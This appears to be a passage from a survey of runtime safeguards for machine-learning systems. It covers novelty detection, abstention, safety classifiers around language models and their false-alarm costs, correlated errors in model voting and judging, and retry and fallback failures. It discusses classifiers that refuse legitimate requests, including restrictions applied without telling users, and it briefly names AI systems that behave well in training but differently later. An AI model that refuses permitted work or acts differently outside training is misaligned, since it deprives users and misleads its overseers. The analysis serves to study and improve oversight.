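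### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

A novelty detector is meant to handle inputs that designers never thought of and so couldn't write limits for. Its developers mark out the region that the training examples occupy, usually in the model's internal representation. When the system is running, the detector measures how far each new input lies from that region and rejects the input if the distance is above a threshold.

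Only one of the five architects had used a novelty check. He found it extremely useful, mostly because it showed where the training data had gaps and supplied new examples to fill them. Any unfamiliar input can serve that purpose, but rejecting one makes sense only if the model is also likely to be wrong about it.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argued that unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs are different things. Let $\Omega(x)$ be the right answer for input $x$ and $f(x)$ the model's answer. They define the model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right:

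$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

A perfect error detector rejects everything outside $D_f$, while a perfect novelty detector rejects everything outside the distribution that the training data came from. The second definition doesn't depend on the model $f$, so a perfect novelty detector would reject the same inputs for an excellent model as for a poor one.

The boundary of "unfamiliar" is also unclear. In one example, a network recognised 93.7% of ordinary small photographs. When the researchers brightened the photographs in steps, accuracy fell to 80.4% at the first step, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. A detector that rejected all the photographs at the first step as unfamiliar would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one.

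To see how much this matters, the researchers paired each of three standard image collections with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets showed new kinds of object, three contained blurred, brightened or pixelated images, and three contained images altered to fool the network. With two network designs, this gave 54 combinations. Because the researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a detector that judged novelty perfectly and count how many of the network's errors it caught.

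Novel objects should suit such a detector best, since any label the network gives them is wrong. Even with these objects, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases. It missed more on the distorted and manipulated images, and also rejected many correct answers.

The 7% miss rate depends on how many of the test images were novel. If half the inputs are novel and the network gets 6.3% of familiar ones wrong, a perfect novelty detector catches about 94% of all errors. If only one input in a hundred is novel, it catches about 14%, because most of the errors are on familiar inputs. Most working systems are probably closer to the second case.

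The detectors can still be useful. Guérin and colleagues recommend testing them on the errors they catch, and found that this changed which of six existing methods looked best. They also improved one detector by leaving out the training images the network had got wrong, so the detector no longer learned to treat them as safe. On average, it then caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, with almost no increase in false alarms.

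Later work has largely adopted this view. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the input is familiar. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, the source of the aircraft-landing figures above, calls novelty at best a rough proxy for error.

### Abstaining when confidence is low

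Many models attach a probability to each answer, and a designer can use it as a check. The system gives the answer if the probability is above a threshold and otherwise abstains, leaving the case to a person or a default. This assumes that the model is more often right when it is more confident, which is usually true on average but can be false for a particular group.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, each containing a misleading cue. In the chest X-rays, for example, the model had to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who most need a diagnosis because they may still be untreated.

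As the models abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five collections. For the group with the lowest accuracy, the results varied:

- On CelebA, a set of portraits in which the model had to identify hair colour, accuracy for this group fell.
- On three collections, including the X-rays, it sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell.
- On MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% when the model abstained on half of all cases. Accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points.

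Average performance and performance for one group can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, a model reads X-rays from 900 patients with the usual signs and 100 without them, and answers only when it is confident.

| | Right, all cases | Accuracy, all cases | Answered | Right, answered | Accuracy, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual signs | 810 of 900 | 90% | 740 | 720 | 97% |
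| No usual signs | 50 of 100 | 50% | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Everyone | 860 of 1,000 | 86% | 790 | 740 | 94% |

For the 100 patients without the usual signs, the model's confidence is high mainly when the missing cue has led to a wrong prediction, and low when the prediction is based on real evidence. Abstaining when confidence is low therefore removes more right answers than wrong ones. A hospital that looked only at the bottom row would conclude that the threshold was working well.

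Jones and colleagues explain the pattern using the margin, which is the model's confidence when its answer is right and the negative of its confidence when its answer is wrong. Abstaining removes the cases with margins near zero. They prove that if a group's margins are symmetrically distributed and meet one further condition, as a bell curve does, abstention raises the group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below 50%. Real margins fit these conditions less neatly, as the mixed results on three of the collections show.

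As a remedy, the researchers also trained models to do about equally well on every group, and found that abstention then helped every group. This training requires knowing who belongs to which group, information developers often lack.

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) found the same problem in other data, using models that predicted people's incomes and abstained when uncertain. The share of high earners they misclassified as low earners (the false-negative rate) differed by up to 40 percentage points between groups, with the largest gap between white men and Black women. A method that also abstains when a prediction looks discriminatory narrowed these differences, but improved overall performance slightly less than abstaining only when uncertain.

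When a system abstains on someone's case, that person may also lose out by waiting longer or getting worse service. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that models tend to be uncertain about groups that are scarce in the training data, so the burden falls on those groups. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns of "strategic abstention", in which an institution uses uncertainty as a pretext for delaying people it would rather not serve.

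*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes dropping the confidence threshold and abstaining only when there is enough data about a subgroup to rule out both possible answers. Small subgroups still get answers, because a handful of cases can't rule out either one. But those answers are based on little evidence, so doctors might not prefer them to abstention.

### Filter models around language models

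Nobody can write a numerical limit for free text, so developers of language models often train a second model to act as a filter. The filter, usually called a classifier, reads the user's request, the model's answer or both, and estimates how likely they are to be harmful. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system blocks the exchange. This assumes that the filter can tell harmful text from harmless text, even in specialist fields. (Models also refuse requests because of how developers trained them, which belongs with robustness training below.)

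The most detailed figures on the drawbacks of these checks come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and was reporting on its own product. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, and that a revised version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The rise in refusals, measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations, amounts to about 19 extra refusals and was not statistically significant.

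The average also hides large differences between users. In the accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam, and 26% of those from GPQA, which contains graduate-level questions. A chemist could therefore find the system unusable while most users noticed nothing. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes but cost more to run.

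Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the successor. A single classifier that examined requests and answers together worked better than two separate ones but increased computing by 50%. Anthropic therefore added a first check that uses much less computing and reuses calculations the main model has already made. The classifier now examines only what the first check flags. Anthropic reports that the system adds about 1% to computing and that its refusal rate for harmless requests was 0.05% over one month.

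This arrangement adds little compute. If the second classifier adds 50% to the compute for a request but sees only 2% of requests, it adds 1% overall. False alarms also become rarer, since the system refuses a request only when both stages flag it. If the first stage flags 2% of harmless requests and the second wrongly confirms one in twenty of those, the system refuses 0.1% of harmless requests. Running five checks in a row, any of which can block a request, makes false alarms more common. The drawback of requiring both stages to agree is that a harmful request gets through if either one misses it. Two stages that each catch 95% of harmful requests will together catch only about 90%, if their misses are independent.

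The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% is probably real, but the figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is an increase over an unfiltered model in a small sample and the second is a rate in live use. The 1% estimate is for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, while the refusal rate comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A measure that is cheap to run can still serve users very badly. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) compares two defences for models that accept images as well as text. One, ECSO, makes the model judge its own first answer and replace it if it seems unsafe, which takes up to four calls to the model and typically costs 1.1 to 2.3 times as much as using no defence. The other, SAGE, cost less per request than ECSO in one setting on a Gemini model, but refused 76% to 100% of harmless requests there.

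OpenAI warns developers in *Cyber Safety* that its systems may misclassify legitimate security work as an attack and send it to an older model. The company expects this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gives no rate. Even an exact share of all traffic would be of limited use, because security researchers send a small share of requests and probably get most of the false alarms.

Fortune (2026) reported a similar case at Anthropic, whose Claude Fable 5 model restricted help with developing advanced language models without telling users. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It later apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible, but warned that false alarms might increase as it refined its classifiers. Users who are wrongly restricted can't complain if they don't know about the restriction, so the developer loses one of its main ways of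 finding out the false-alarm rate.

### When many false alarms are acceptable

Fable 5 is also the clearest case of a developer choosing a high false-alarm rate. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". A request must look clearly safe to get through, so fewer harmful ones do. Anthropic set a much larger margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

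Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because misuse could be catastrophic, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A less capable Claude model answered those questions instead, which harms users less than an outright refusal would.

The net-benefit formula from the previous section supports this reasoning if the harm is large enough. Suppose that one request in a million comes from somebody who wants to build a weapon, and that a filter catches 90% of such requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. It blocks about 11,000 harmless requests for each dangerous one it stops. If each false alarm costs a user \$1, the filter breaks even when stopping a dangerous request is worth about \$11,000. If only one in 10,000 of the dangerous requests it stops would have led to an attack, the filter pays for itself when an attack would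 cost more than about \$110 million. A serious biological attack could easily cost more than that. Reducing false alarms can also be dangerous, as Uber's braking delay shows (see the discussion of automated vehicles below).

This argument can justify almost any filter if the harm is terrible enough, so a designer still has to ask how much of the harm the filter prevents. *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a new classifier that Anthropic trained after Amazon researchers found a way around the model's safeguards. The classifier blocks their method in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic had found that several weaker models could produce the same results, and says that the method gave access only to routine defensive work. By that account, the new classifier prevented little harm directly. It may still have been worth having, because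 the US government had imposed export controls on the model after learning of the method and lifted them once Anthropic had responded.

A designer should also compare the filter with a better one. In August 2026, two months after the launch, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier and cut diverted biology requests by about 85%. The company says the new version still generally catches dangerous material. If so, most of the earlier false alarms gave no lasting protection, but Anthropic says the alternative to accepting them was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months. That is a reasonable defence of a temporary filter, though the company did not publish detection rates from before and after the change, so outsiders can't check that the protection stayed the same.

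Independent tests give some idea of what users lost in the meantime. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56% when its safeguards intervened. The loss was much smaller on Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate was 22.0% across all tasks, including those its safeguards had sent to an older model.

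A developer can also accept more false alarms if an alarm doesn't block anything. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a check in which Claude assesses each conversation after answering and flags suspicious ones for later review. The check's reported false-alarm rate is 1%, twenty times the refusal rate of the blocking system described above, but the user still gets an answer. Anthropic says the check finds 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Those figures measure agreement with another classifier, which also makes mistakes. Because the check runs after Claude answers, it can't stop the first harmful reply, so Anthropic still uses its blocking filters too.

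## Backup models and voting when the models make the same mistakes

Redundancy is supposed to supply a good output where checks and filters can only stop a bad one, by giving the system more than one model for the same job. Myllyaho and colleagues describe several versions, all borrowed from conventional software. In replication, the system runs copies of a single model. With diverse backups, it has different models trained for the same task, and when a check finds an error in the first model's output, the system passes the input to the second. In voting, several models process every input, and the system takes the majority's answer or, for numbers, perhaps the median or average.

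The extra models always add cost. Whether they reduce errors depends on how often they are wrong about the same inputs.

### Copies of the same component

Replication can't correct a model's own mistakes, as with the bank's two copies of one loan model. Myllyaho and colleagues included replication in their interviews only because an earlier paper mentioned it, and couldn't think of a good use for it themselves.

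The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket failed in June 1996 because its backup unit had the same software fault as its main unit. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket had two units for measuring its attitude and movement, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. About 37 seconds after engine ignition began, the active unit's software could not convert a number because it was too large. The unit reported the error and shut down, as its specification required for any such error. The standby unit had already shut down for the same reason. Without guidance data, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

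This was a common-cause failure, in which supposedly separate components fail for one shared reason. The shutdown rule also did harm, because neither unit was broken and the calculation that failed, left over from Ariane 4, had no use after lift-off. The Inquiry Board blamed a culture of planning only for random hardware failures, for which shutting down and switching to a backup makes sense. It recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates instead of shutting down.

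### The arithmetic of voting

Different models may make different mistakes. Suppose three models each misread 10% of brain scans, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when two or three of them are wrong, which happens with probability

$$3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 0.028$$

Voting therefore reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.8%.

Now suppose all three models still have a 10% error rate, but they all misread the same 4% of scans. Each model then misreads $0.06/0.96 = 6.25\%$ of the remaining scans. If those remaining errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 1.1% of all scans, plus the shared 4%, or about 5.1% in total. Adding more models with the same shared errors cannot bring the total below 4%.

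Engineers often summarise the overlap as a correlation. If each model is wrong with probability $p$, and two of them are wrong together with probability $j$, the correlation of their errors is

$$\rho = \frac{j - p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

which is about 0.38 in this example. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses the correlation to estimate how many independent votes $N$ correlated ones are worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

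At a correlation of 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6. At 0.1, a thousand are worth about ten, as *Odds Law* (2026) points out.

These figures describe how much the vote varies by chance. They don't say whether it settles on the right answer. *Odds Law* also proves that if shared causes never push the voters below a 50% chance of being right, a large enough majority still finds the truth. But if they do push the voters below 50%, voting makes things worse. Suppose scans from a new machine confuse all three models, so that each is right only 40% of the time. Even if their errors on these scans are independent, the majority is right with probability

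$$3(0.4)^2(0.6) + (0.4)^3 = 0.352$$

A hospital would do better on these scans with one model than with three. This calculation assumes two possible answers. With more than two, the wrong votes may split among several answers, leaving the right answer with the most votes.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Long before model ensembles, software engineers hoped to get independent errors from N-version programming, in which separate teams write $N$ programs from the same specification and the system takes the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

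Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They weren't allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

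The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, including two cases in which eight failed. The published statistics imply that if the programs had failed independently, there would have been only about 126 cases with more than one failure.

Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot one of these possibilities. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

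Algirdas Avižienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected to the experiment. They said that the student programmers' methods were too casual, that the task was too small to allow much diversity, and that a more disciplined UCLA experiment had found few identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that different faults can cause failures on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't test independence. They added that UCLA's 64-page specification had prescribed the algorithms, leaving little room for diversity. They also cited a later NASA-led experiment, whose team included one of their critics, that had reached the same conclusion.

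The reply gives only one side, but its argument about independence is convincing, since the critics offered no statistical test of their own. Its figures also show that voting greatly reduced failures. A single program failed in about 700 cases per million on average, and three programs voting failed in about 40. Three independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have failed in about one when voting. In the NASA experiment, voting cut the failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%. The benefit was much smaller in an early UCLA experiment with poorer programs, where voting cut the failure rate from 27% to 20%, although the 100 test cases may have been unusually hard. Many learned models have error rates closer to those of the UCLA programs than to those of Knight and Leveson's.

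Knight and Leveson objected to relying on voting for extreme reliability, not to voting itself. Critical aircraft systems, for example, are required to average no more than one failure per billion hours of operation, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at such levels.

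### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programmers who never communicate can still produce programs that fail together. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all possible programmers whose programs would fail on input $x$. The average failure rate is $p = E[\theta]$. If two programmers are picked at random, the probability that both of their programs fail on the same input is

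$$E[\theta^2] = p^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

Under independence, both models would fail together with probability $p^2$, which requires $\theta$ to be the same for every input. If some inputs are harder than others, the variance of $\theta$ is positive and joint failures are more common than they would be under independence.

Even a little variation in difficulty between inputs can make voting much less effective than the independence formula implies. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, about 99% of inputs cause no failures, and each of the rest causes between 1% and 10% of programs to fail. The average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. Voting among five programs reduces this about a hundredfold, whereas the reduction would be more than 100,000-fold under the independence formula. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, compared with five by that formula.

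Their model also shows when extra votes lower accuracy. Suppose each model is right 99% of the time on nine-tenths of inputs and 40% of the time on the rest, and errors are independent once the input is given:

| Models voting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93.1% |
| 3 | 93.5% |
| 5 | 93.2% |
| 7 | 92.9% |
| 25 | 91.5% |

Three models eliminate nearly all the errors on easy inputs. Each additional pair mostly makes the majority more likely to be wrong on hard ones. Seven models do worse than one and cost seven times as much to run. The average accuracy of 93.1% doesn't show this.

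Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives an average over all the programmers who might have been picked. A particular pair of programs can fail on completely different inputs, so designers can still look for components that complement each other.

### Language models that share mistakes

Language models trained by different companies might be expected to make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. One covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the other covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

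When two models on the first leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second leaderboard, which had more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

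This measures how similar wrong answers are, but not how often two models are wrong together, which a designer also needs to know. Random choice is also a weak baseline, because some wrong answers look plausible to anyone. Mistakes in the answer key might explain part of the result for accurate models, since two models that both give the true answer would be counted as making the same mistake.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also report that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure adjusts for how much two models would agree simply because both are accurate. The models in both studies are now old, so designers shouldn't assume the same figures hold for newer ones.

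Similar mistakes are a particular problem when one model checks another, because a judge that would have made the same mistake marks it as correct. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the solutions. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but were still significant. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. Kim and colleagues found a similar bias towards models less accurate than the judge.

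### Whether voting helps in practice

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave a multiple-choice test to 15 models. The majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes the poor result to correlated errors, but giving weak models' votes the same weight as strong models' votes probably also contributed.

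At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. If each question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right on about 98.7% of them. The 98.4% figure is therefore weak evidence of what a better way of combining the answers could achieve.

*SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges. The best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. Letting models debate was worse, since no debate did as well as its strongest member alone.

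Developers also sample several answers to the same question from one model and take a vote among them. *Model Capability Dominates* tried to make these votes less correlated in competition mathematics by having the model use different strategies, such as working backwards from the goal. This didn't work, and the model's ability mattered far more.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models with overlapping training data can't be fully independent, but reports that errors in committees of different models were uncorrelated enough for voting to help. Using a committee as an automated judge also made it harder to mislead with instructions hidden in the text being judged, because an attacker has to fool most of the models with the same text.

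Weaker models can improve a vote more than stronger ones if they make different mistakes. Suppose a designer has one model that is right 90% of the time. Adding two models that make exactly the same mistakes would leave the accuracy of a majority vote at 90%, while adding two that are each right 85% of the time but have independent errors would raise it to 95.2%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) recommends choosing models by the information they add.

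If that isn't possible, designers can change how they count votes. *Hidden Clones* (2026) considers models from one family that nearly always agree. Five such models in a committee of seven would decide every vote, though together they would provide little more information than one. The paper proposes holding a vote within each family, then a vote among the families, which can help when families differ in size and each is right more than half the time. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes examining the models' reasoning instead of counting their answers.

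A simple majority may also be the wrong threshold. If accepting faulty code does much more harm than rejecting good code, a team may want to accept code only when four out of five models approve it. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used votes from 28 language models on four tasks to show that correlated errors can change which threshold gives the lowest loss. A team that assumes the models' errors are independent could therefore choose the wrong threshold.

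### Stacking different safety techniques

Using different kinds of safeguard doesn't guarantee that they fail independently. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten techniques for keeping an AI system from causing harm, each with a 10% chance of failing. If any one working technique is enough to prevent harm, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion when they fail independently, but 10% when they always fail together.

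The paper compares seven real techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail. For example, Dung and Mai think six of the seven could fail if a system behaves well in training but differently in new situations. Learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model all fit easily into current training methods, and they share nearly all their weaknesses. Two other techniques complement each other better. One has models debate in front of a human judge, and the other identifies and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.

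Dung and Mai base these judgements on reasoning, not measurement, and call them exploratory. They are also inconsistent about a technique called iterated amplification, which they rate as safe from deception and collusion in their table but describe in the text as possibly prone to both. Two techniques can share a weakness without always failing together, so the table can't give a probability of joint failure and is most useful as a list of combinations to test.

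### What to measure before paying for redundancy

A designer should run the candidate models on the same labelled inputs and count how often they are wrong together, because this number can't be worked out from each model's accuracy alone. Suppose a company's invoice model misreads 100 of 1,000 test invoices, and a proposed backup misreads 50, which makes it 95% accurate. If the backup's errors are unrelated to the main model's, about five of them fall among those 100 invoices, and the backup can correct the other 95. If 40 of its errors fall among them, the same backup can correct only 60.

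To evaluate voting, it is useful to measure how often a majority of the models are wrong and how often they give the same wrong answer. If three models give three different answers, the system can detect that something is wrong and pass the case to a person. Some early safety systems compared two programs to detect errors in this way. Swedish railway software, for example, turned the signals red if its two programs disagreed. This only works if there is a safe response to disagreement, and it doesn't help when both programs make the same mistake.

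The test should include conditions that might confuse every model at once, such as scans from a new machine. The designer should report those results separately, because Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation could describe how joint errors vary between inputs. The designer should also compare the vote with the best single model, and repeat the comparison whenever a model in the vote changes.

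### Routing and bandit allocation

When models have different strengths, a designer can use an input switch to pick one model for each input instead of running them all. Myllyaho and colleagues found specialised models already in use. Suppose 90% of a company's invoices are printed and the rest are handwritten. One model reads 99.5% of printed invoices and 90% of handwritten ones correctly, while another reads 95% of printed invoices and 98% of handwritten ones correctly. The first model alone is right 98.55% of the time. A switch that sends every printed invoice to the first model and every handwritten one to the second raises this to 99.35%, and only one model runs on each invoice.

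The switch doesn't need the models' errors to be independent, but it does need to recognise the type of input. In this example, the gain disappears if it sends more than about one in six invoices of each type to the wrong model. The switch also uses only one model's output for each input, so no other model can mask an error.

A multi-armed bandit is useful when nobody knows in advance which model will do best. If one model is best at nearly everything, a bandit gradually shifts requests to it, while in a vote the weaker models can outvote it. On the Colombian law test, the best model beat the vote by 6.2 percentage points and would need one-fifteenth as many model calls. But if the bandit keeps sending 10% of requests to weaker models, and they are right five percentage points less often, overall accuracy falls by half a percentage point.

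The bandit also needs quick feedback, which a video recommender gets from clicks. A bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and it never finds out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

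## Retries, default answers and fallback software

Voting can correct an error that nobody has noticed. Most other ways of recovering start only after the software has detected a problem, such as a missing answer or a negative age. The usual steps are these:

- A timeout limits how long the system waits for a component before it treats the request as failed.
- A retry sends the same request again.
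- A circuit breaker stops all requests to a component for a while once too many have failed.
- A default output is an answer that designers prepare in advance. In an example from Myllyaho and colleagues, a media site whose recommender returns nothing shows its most popular items, so that the front page isn't empty.
- A backup model or a simpler program produces an answer in another way.

Retries, default answers and fallback software can all save a request that would otherwise have failed. But retries can also overload a component that is already failing, and default answers and fallback software can hide problems.

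### How long to wait

A timeout is a kind of check, so it can also raise a false alarm, by cutting off a request that was about to succeed. AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes how engineers at Amazon's cloud-computing business pick an acceptable share of false alarms, such as 0.1%, and set the timeout to the time within which 99.9% of requests normally finish. If they set it too low, a slight slowdown can make every request time out, and the retries then slow the service further.

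A timeout that is too long can be just as bad. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on running large services, gives an example of a system that can work on 1,000 requests at once. It receives 1,000 a second and finishes each in a tenth of a second, so it normally uses a tenth of its capacity. Then a fault prevents 5% of requests from ever finishing. With a timeout of 100 seconds, the system would need room for 5,000 stuck requests, five times its capacity, and about 80% of all requests would fail. With a timeout of one second, it would need room for only 50 stuck requests, and the other 95% of requests would go through as usual.

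### How retries multiply

Retries work well against brief, random faults. If 1% of requests fail independently, a single retry reduces failures to one in 10,000 and adds only 1% to the load.

Retries work badly when overload causes the failures. In one of Google's examples, a server can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which clients retry a second later, in addition to sending the next 10,100. The server then rejects 200, then 300, and may eventually crash, shifting its load to other servers. Reducing new traffic to 9,000 requests a second may not end the failure, because retries can keep the server overloaded.

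Retries also multiply when several layers of software each retry failed requests. Suppose the code in a user's browser calls a front-end server, which calls a back-end server, which queries a database. If the database is overloaded and each of the three layers makes up to four attempts, one click can lead to $4^3 = 64$ queries. AWS gives an example in which five layers with three attempts each produce 243 queries. Each layer's programmers may have thought a few retries were harmless. In a product built on a language model, the company may also have to pay for every attempt.

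The standard remedy is to retry at only one layer, which would reduce the 64 queries to four. Engineers also lengthen the wait after each attempt and add a random delay, so that thousands of clients don't all retry at the same moment. Google also suggests a retry budget, such as 60 retries a minute for each running program, after which failed requests are not retried.

Repeating a request can do harm even when the system has plenty of capacity. If a payment request times out after the bank has made the payment, a retry may pay the bill twice unless programmers have designed the request so that repeating it has no further effect.

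### Errors that come back

A retry helps only if the second attempt can turn out differently. The architects whom Myllyaho and colleagues interviewed distinguished individual errors, which happen occasionally or on particular inputs, from systematic errors, which affect many inputs or a whole type of problem. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, repeating the request can't fix either kind. A language model's output is usually partly random, so a second attempt may differ, but if the first answer was based on a wrong interpretation of the question, the second probably will be too.

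Suppose a language model extracts data from contracts, 5% of its replies are unreadable, and the system retries up to three times. If the bad replies occur at random, retrying adds about 5% to the number of calls, and only about six contracts in a million still fail. If the same 5% of contracts always produce an unreadable reply, retrying adds 15% more calls, and 5% still fail. Both cases have the same initial failure rate, but a designer can tell them apart by resending a sample of failed requests and counting how many succeed.

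Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, describe an AI system that received malformed data from a tool and kept retrying all weekend, running up \$2,400 in charges. The programmers had not made the delays between retries increase, and they had not listed this error as one the system should not retry. Longer delays would have reduced the bill, and a limit on attempts would have ended the loop. The software that AWS now supplies to programmers retries only errors that are plausibly temporary, such as a dropped connection.

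### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker prevents endless retries by cutting off a failing component. Paul and Nandy tested one that does this after five failures in 30 seconds. For the next 30 seconds, the rest of the system immediately gets a prepared response instead of waiting for a timeout.

AWS is wary of circuit breakers because they make a system switch between two modes of behavior, which is hard to test, and because they can lengthen recovery. IEEE Computer Society's *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* explains that recovery can take longer because the breaker blocks all requests, even though the struggling service could often still handle some. Both describe a token bucket as an alternative. Each retry uses up a token, and once the tokens run out, clients can retry only at a fixed rate, though first attempts still go through.

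A breaker that counts error codes also usually stays closed when a learned component fails, because most learned components return wrong answers with the same success code as right ones. Paul and Nandy therefore say that the breaker should also track measures of quality, such as the relevance of retrieved documents. That makes sense, but false alarms from those measures can then trip the breaker, and each one that does affects everyone's requests for 30 seconds.

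### Failures that nobody notices

A default output can hide a failure completely. If a video site's recommender stops working, the surrounding code catches the error and shows popular videos instead. The page loads quickly, the server reports success, and the health checks pass, so no alarm goes off even though quality has fallen. This silent degradation is the software version of the problem Avižienis and colleagues described, in which spare parts take over from broken ones until no spares are left.

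Silent degradation is common even without a fallback. Paul and Nandy studied 150 incidents in systems built from several AI components, 97 of them from 12 open-source projects and 53 from companies. Silent degradation occurred in 51%, and people took 4.2 days on average to detect it, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. Endless retries and similar loops accounted for 6%.

In one of the company incidents, a system answered questions by searching for relevant documents and passing them to a language model. To compare questions with documents, the search used another model to turn both into lists of numbers. A scheduled job changed that model for the documents but not for the questions, so the two sets of numbers were no longer comparable. The search still returned the usual number of documents, but most were irrelevant, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days until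 a user complained.

Paul and Nandy don't report how many of the silent failures involved a fallback, so their study can't show how often fallbacks hide faults. They included only incidents that had a documented cause and had affected users or alerted an engineer. The sample omits silent failures that nobody has found yet, so the true share and delay may well be higher.

A rough calculation with these delays shows how a default answer can become harmful. Suppose the video site gets 1,000 visits a minute, and 10% of them lead to a click on a recommendation. When the model fails, showing popular videos instead gets clicks on 6% of visits, while leaving the space empty gets none.

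| What the site does | Time until someone notices | Clicks lost by then |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the space empty | 12 minutes | 1,200 |
| Shows popular videos, no alert | 4.2 days | about 242,000 |
| Shows popular videos and alerts engineers | 12 minutes | 480 |

The default loses fewer clicks per minute, but without an alert it loses them for 500 times as long. It does better than the empty space only if somebody notices the failure within half an hour. The example leaves out visitors who would give up on the site after seeing an empty page, and real delays vary considerably around these averages. Still, adding an alert takes very little effort compared with the difference between the last two rows.

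### What the fault-injection tests found

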